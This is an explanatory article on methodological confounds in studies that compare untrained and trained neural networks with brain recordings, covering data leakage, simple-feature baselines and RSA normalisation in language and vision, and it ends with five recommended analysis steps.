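The survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023) suggests from this result that architecture contributes at least as much as learning to a model's match with the brain. According to *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026), the result also inspired a new architecture that reportedly matched brain data better than earlier ones.

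An untrained network's score shows only that its activations contain something that predicts brain recordings. Random layers preserve much of the information in their input, so what predicts the recordings could be a property of the text unrelated to how the architecture processes language.

### Repeated words

For *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022), Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues scanned 51 people while they listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*. They compared four kinds of model with the same vocabulary and training texts: GloVe, an LSTM, and small versions of BERT and GPT-2, with up to four layers. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, so an untrained GloVe is a list of random vectors.

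The table gives the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity in the quarter of voxels that responded most reliably, and how much that correlation rose after training. The untrained scores for BERT and GPT-2 are calculated from their differences from the LSTM's score. All three models have four layers.

| Model | Untrained score | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.063 | 0.015 |
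| LSTM | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| BERT | 0.056 | 0.044 |
| GPT-2 | 0.047 | 0.045 |

The untrained transformers did worse than random vectors, so their architecture lowered the score. Pasquiou and colleagues suggest that untrained models predict brain activity mostly because the brain responds similarly each time a word is repeated. A fixed random vector for "the" lets the regression learn the average response to "the" from one part of the story and reuse it in another. In an untrained transformer, the vector for "the" changes with the surrounding words, which makes the word harder to recognise. Probes use the same shortcut when they memorise the grammatical tags of words.

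This explanation fits the ranking, but Pasquiou and colleagues did not test it by removing repeated words. The speed of the narration may also contribute, because they added up the effects of all the words spoken in the seconds before each scan.

Training improved predictions most in voxels that were largely different from those the untrained models predicted best. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by only 18%. The transformers also predicted brain activity worse than the LSTM before training but better afterwards, so an architecture's untrained score is a poor guide to how well it will predict brain activity once trained.

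### Leakage between neighbouring scans

Pasquiou and colleagues tested their regressions on whole ten-minute runs kept out of the training data. Many other studies split their data in a way that lets information leak from the training set into the test set.

Schrimpf and colleagues focused on a functional MRI dataset in which people read passages of three or four sentences, with one scan after each sentence. They assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random. If a fifth of the sentences are used for testing, a test sentence from a four-sentence passage has a more than 99% chance of having at least one other sentence from that passage in the training set. The functional MRI signal changes slowly, so a regression can predict the response to a test sentence from the responses to nearby training sentences.

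Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, measured this effect with a feature that contains no language at all. They gave each scan its own column, with a 1 for that scan and 0 for the others, then blurred the values within each passage. With one possible amount of blurring, two passages A and B would look like this:

| Sentence | Columns for passage A | Columns for passage B |
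|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1, 0.61, 0.14, 0.01 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A2 | 0.61, 1, 0.61, 0.14 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A3 | 0.14, 0.61, 1, 0.61 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| B1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0.61, 0.14, 0.01 |

Suppose A1 and A3 are in the training set, A2 is in the test set, and a voxel responded strongly throughout passage A. The regression learns to associate the columns for passage A with a strong response, so it correctly predicts a strong response for A2. If all of passage A is in the test set, those columns are zero throughout training, and the regression can only predict the average response.

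Using shuffled splits, Feghhi and colleagues compared this feature with GPT2-XL on the same three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues used. The first dataset consists of two experiments, and the second comes from electrodes placed on the surface of the brain.

| Recordings | Score of the time feature | Share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that the time feature also explains |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, first experiment | Higher than GPT2-XL | 81.5% |
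| Passages, second experiment | Higher than GPT2-XL | 62.7% |
| Single sentences, electrodes | 91.6% of GPT2-XL | 56.8% |
| Stories, functional MRI | 103.6 times GPT2-XL | Not reported |

A high score on a shuffled split is therefore weak evidence that a model processes language as people do. Feghhi and colleagues recommend contiguous splits, which keep each passage, sentence or story entirely in either the training set or the test set.

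The choice of split can reverse a conclusion. The early and late layers of GPT2-XL predicted the passage data best with shuffled splits, but the middle layers did best with contiguous splits. Layer scores from the two kinds of split correlated at −0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second. With contiguous splits, GPT2-XL predicted the story data no better than the average response did.

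### Sentence length and position

Leakage can't explain why untrained models still predict the passage data with contiguous splits. Feghhi and colleagues tried two simple features, the number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage. To measure how much of a network's success the simple features explain, they fitted the regression with the features alone and again with the network added:

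share explained = 1 − (*R*² with both − *R*² with simple features alone) / *R*² with the network alone

Feghhi and colleagues measured *R*² on held-out data. In the first experiment, the trained GPT2-XL alone had an *R*² of 0.0315, the simple features alone 0.0147, and both together 0.0340. Adding the network to the simple features therefore raised *R*² by 0.0193, so the simple features explained 1 − 0.0193/0.0315, or about 39%, of the trained network's *R*².

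The share for the untrained GPT2-XL, averaged over ten sets of random weights, was 98.4% in the first experiment and 100.0% in the second. Adding the untrained network did not significantly improve predictions for any voxel after correction for multiple comparisons. In the electrode recordings, a feature for a word's position in its sentence was also enough to account for the untrained network's score.

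An untrained transformer can encode a sentence's position and length without processing language. GPT2-XL adds a vector to each token that depends only on the token's position in the text. Even when these vectors are random, sentences at the same place in different passages receive similar ones. The network's non-linear step turns values that average zero into values with a positive average, which gives every token a common component. Feghhi and colleagues represented a sentence by the sum of its token vectors, so a 15-token sentence contains 1.5 times as much of this component as a 10-token sentence. Averaging the vectors instead would remove this length signal.

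Earlier studies used only the last token's vector, so length and position may have entered their regressions differently. But when the model reads the whole passage, the last token's position still gives the number of tokens so far.

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* reaches the same conclusion with position and word rate (the number of words in a given time). With contiguous splits, these two features explained more than 98% of what untrained GPT2-XL predicted in each of three datasets.

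Position may still matter for how brains process language. Feghhi and colleagues note that the electrode recordings contain a strong positional signal, which probably reflects people building up the meaning of a sentence. But if counting the words predicts this signal as well as an untrained transformer does, the transformer's score is not evidence that its architecture resembles the brain.

Trained models contain more than simple features, but simple features also explain much of how well they predict brain activity. The table shows the share of the trained GPT2-XL's explained variance that simple features accounted for as Feghhi and colleagues added them one at a time.

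| Features | First experiment (%) | Second experiment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1 | 60.7 |
| Plus a fixed vector for each word | 81.2 | 90.1 |
| Plus a vector for each sense of a word | 86.2 | 92.5 |
| Plus sentence structure | 89.9 | 97.8 |

The last row is less simple than the others because Feghhi and colleagues took its sentence-structure features from a language model's own activations. They acknowledge that the gap between simple and complex features might be much larger in datasets with more recordings per person. The evidence against the untrained models is stronger, because those models explained almost nothing beyond what two simple features explained.

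### What remains for the architecture

The best evidence that something other than learning contributes comes from changing the initial weights. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (2024) found that an untrained language model with its usual initial weights predicted brain responses quite well. When the researchers instead drew every weight from a normal distribution, the score fell to about zero. The paper suggests that developers have chosen initial weights that help a model learn, and that these may be comparable to structure that evolution has built into the brain.

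Both networks had the same architecture, so architecture alone cannot account for the higher score. The difference also does not show that the usual initial weights are brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues list this study among those that used shuffled splits, so the usual weights may have scored higher only because they preserved more of what the sentences in a passage have in common. Repeating the comparison with contiguous splits, and with sentence length and position in the baseline, would test this.

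Another control trains the network on a different kind of data. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) tested three transformers trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. On the 243 sentences of the second passage experiment, they scored at most 0.03 relative to the noise ceiling, while the weakest model trained on text scored 0.23.

The protein models make it unlikely that just any trained transformer would predict these recordings. But they are a poor test of architecture, because their vocabulary consists of amino acids, so they may have lost the English words before the first layer. An untrained text model would have kept the vocabulary, but Parra did not test one. The gap between 0.03 and 0.23 also doesn't show that the text models used anything more complex than word identity and sentence length.

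Parra also set the text models' position vectors to zero, which lowered their scores by up to 0.4. Parra attributes the drop to the loss of sentence structure, but it could equally be due to the loss of the simple position signal, or to running a trained network in a state that never occurred in training. Parra does not say whether the sentences of each passage were kept together in cross-validation, so leakage may have raised the text models' scores as well.

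Jia argues that prediction scores alone do not show that language models align with brains. The model's features beat a simple baseline in 196 of the 414 prediction results, but did not beat the stricter controls in any of those 196. To pass, the features had to beat the best of several controls, so features slightly better than each control could still have lost to whichever one scored highest by chance. None of the controls was an untrained network, so the study does not measure how much architecture contributes to the scores.

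### Untrained networks and the visual cortex

In vision, Truzzi and Cusack (2020) and Kazemian and colleagues (2025) reported that untrained convolutional networks can model the visual cortex about as well as trained ones. But in the study of universal dimensions, untrained networks predicted activity in a late visual area of monkeys less than half as well as trained ones.

Leutenegger had also reported that untrained networks predicted V1 activity better than trained ones. He later re-analysed this result in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) and traced the advantage to how he had normalised the recordings. The re-analysis is an unreviewed, single-author preprint.

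He compared a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with untrained versions of it. He based his original claim on THINGS, a functional MRI dataset in which three people saw 720 images of objects. The untrained network's RSA score was 0.030 higher than the trained one's. For the re-analysis, he added the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), using 515 photographs that all eight participants had seen three times.

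#### How a shared response profile changes the distances

Some voxels respond more strongly than others to almost every image, so all images share a pattern of strong and weak responses. Leutenegger measured the distance between two images as one minus the correlation between their responses across voxels. This distance depends on whether the researcher first subtracts each voxel's average response.

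Suppose each image's response is the shared profile multiplied by a strength, plus a pattern specific to that image. These patterns all have the same size, average zero across voxels and are uncorrelated with one another. The strength is 3 for two high-contrast images and 1 for two low-contrast images.

| Pair of images | Distance without centring | Distance with centring |
|---|---|---|
| Both high contrast | 0.10 | 0.57 |
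| One high, one low | 0.33 | 1.71 |
| Both low contrast | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Without centring, the two low-contrast images are the least similar pair, because the shared profile makes up less of their response. After centring, they are as similar as the two high-contrast images. RSA compares the order of the distances, so centring can change which network gets the higher score.

A network's units can also share a profile because their average activations differ. Leutenegger calculated the distances that would arise if only the strength of the profile mattered, then correlated them with the actual distances. In NSD, the correlation was 0.88 for the uncentred brain responses, 0.56 for the untrained network and 0.21 for the trained one.

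The trained and untrained networks both weakly predicted the brain's response amplitude, Leutenegger's term for how strongly each image drove the profile. Each network's amplitudes correlated with the brain's at only about 0.19. But amplitude affected the untrained network's distances more, so the same weak correlation raised its RSA score more.

The table gives the untrained network's score minus the trained network's. For the third row, Leutenegger removed the amplitude structure from both the brain's and the network's distances before correlating them.

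| Analysis | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, raw brain responses | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| RSA, raw brain responses, standardised network units | +0.002 | −0.004 |
| RSA, raw brain responses, amplitude structure removed | +0.021 | −0.009 |
| RSA, brain responses normalised within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |
| Regression | −0.043 | −0.054 |

The original analysis normalised each voxel across all of a participant's sessions. The 720 images came from one session, whose average differed from the overall average, so a shared profile remained. Normalising within that session reduced the advantage from 0.030 to 0.005.

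Under regression, the trained network predicted brain activity better than the untrained one in both datasets. Regression fits a separate constant for each voxel, which absorbs the shared profile. The profile therefore cannot explain reports that untrained networks do well under regression, and Leutenegger's result does not by itself refute the earlier studies.

Before loading the raw data, he predicted in writing that raw responses would create the advantage in NSD, and this held for all eight participants. That makes the explanation more convincing than if he had found it afterwards. The explanation is less complete for THINGS, where an advantage of 0.021 remained after he removed the amplitude structure. The untrained network also stayed ahead there when he used Euclidean distance, which centring does not affect, and he has no explanation for this. Of the paper's 88 predictions, 24 failed.

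Leutenegger also tried 28 distinct combinations of distance measure and normalisation. In THINGS, five clearly favoured the untrained network, nine the trained one, and 14 were inconclusive. In NSD with its standard normalisation, none favoured the untrained network. A researcher who ran only one of the THINGS analyses could have reported any of the three outcomes.

The handling of batch normalisation also affected RSA scores. In one participant, the scores for two untrained networks differed by 0.047, depending on whether Leutenegger had recomputed the stored means and standard deviations. This exceeded the untrained network's 0.028 advantage over the trained one in the same analysis. Regression scores for the two untrained networks differed by only 0.002.

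#### Brightness and contrast

Simple features are a strong baseline in vision too. Leutenegger computed the brightness and local contrast of each image and averaged them within the cells of a grid. With a four-by-four grid, this gives 32 numbers per image. The table shows the correlation between recorded V1 activity and the activity predicted by regression.

| Features | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
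| Brightness and contrast | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Trained network | 0.086 | 0.395 |
| Untrained network | Below trained | 0.342 |

The baseline beat every network he tested by regression, at every grid size and in both datasets, although he did not test whether the differences were significant. In an object-selective area in NSD, both networks beat the baseline. Brightness and contrast are therefore a serious rival explanation for scores in early vision, but a less complete one for later areas.

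The networks might still predict some V1 activity that the brightness and contrast baseline does not. Leutenegger tried to measure this by fitting both together, but the combined regression often did worse than the baseline alone. Extra features can worsen predictions by making the regression overfit, so this result does not show that the networks had nothing to add.

### Testing an untrained brain score

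These cases suggest five steps for a researcher who finds that an untrained network predicts brain activity.

1. *Use contiguous splits.* Keep whole passages, stories or scanning runs together. As a check, run the regression on a feature that encodes only closeness in time. It should do no better than predicting the average response.
2. *Build a baseline from simple features.* For text, these include sentence length, position, word rate and word identity. For images, they include brightness and contrast. The features should cover anything that the network could pass on without having learned it.
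3. *Measure the unique variance explained.* Fit the baseline alone, then with the network added, and report the increase in *R*² on held-out data. Regressions usually penalise large weights, and a single penalty for all features can suppress a few simple ones that sit beside thousands of activations. Feghhi and colleagues therefore gave small sets of features their own penalty. If the combined fit does worse than the baseline, the regression needs fixing before anyone interprets the result.
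4. *Report RSA with and without centring.* Do this for both the voxels and the network's units, and normalise brain responses within each session. If the ranking of the networks changes, the score alone cannot support a claim about architecture.
5. *Repeat the analysis on a second dataset.* It should come from different recordings and stimuli, and the researcher should fix the analysis before looking at the new results.

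The third step can change how much credit the architecture gets. In this invented example, simple features alone have an *R*² of 0.030.

| Network | *R*² alone | *R*² with simple features | Unique variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| Trained | 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.018 |

Almost all of the architecture's apparent contribution came from simple features that the researcher could have computed without a network. The untrained network scores 0.024, which is 60% of the trained network's 0.040, but it explains only 0.001 beyond those features, compared with 0.018 for the trained network.
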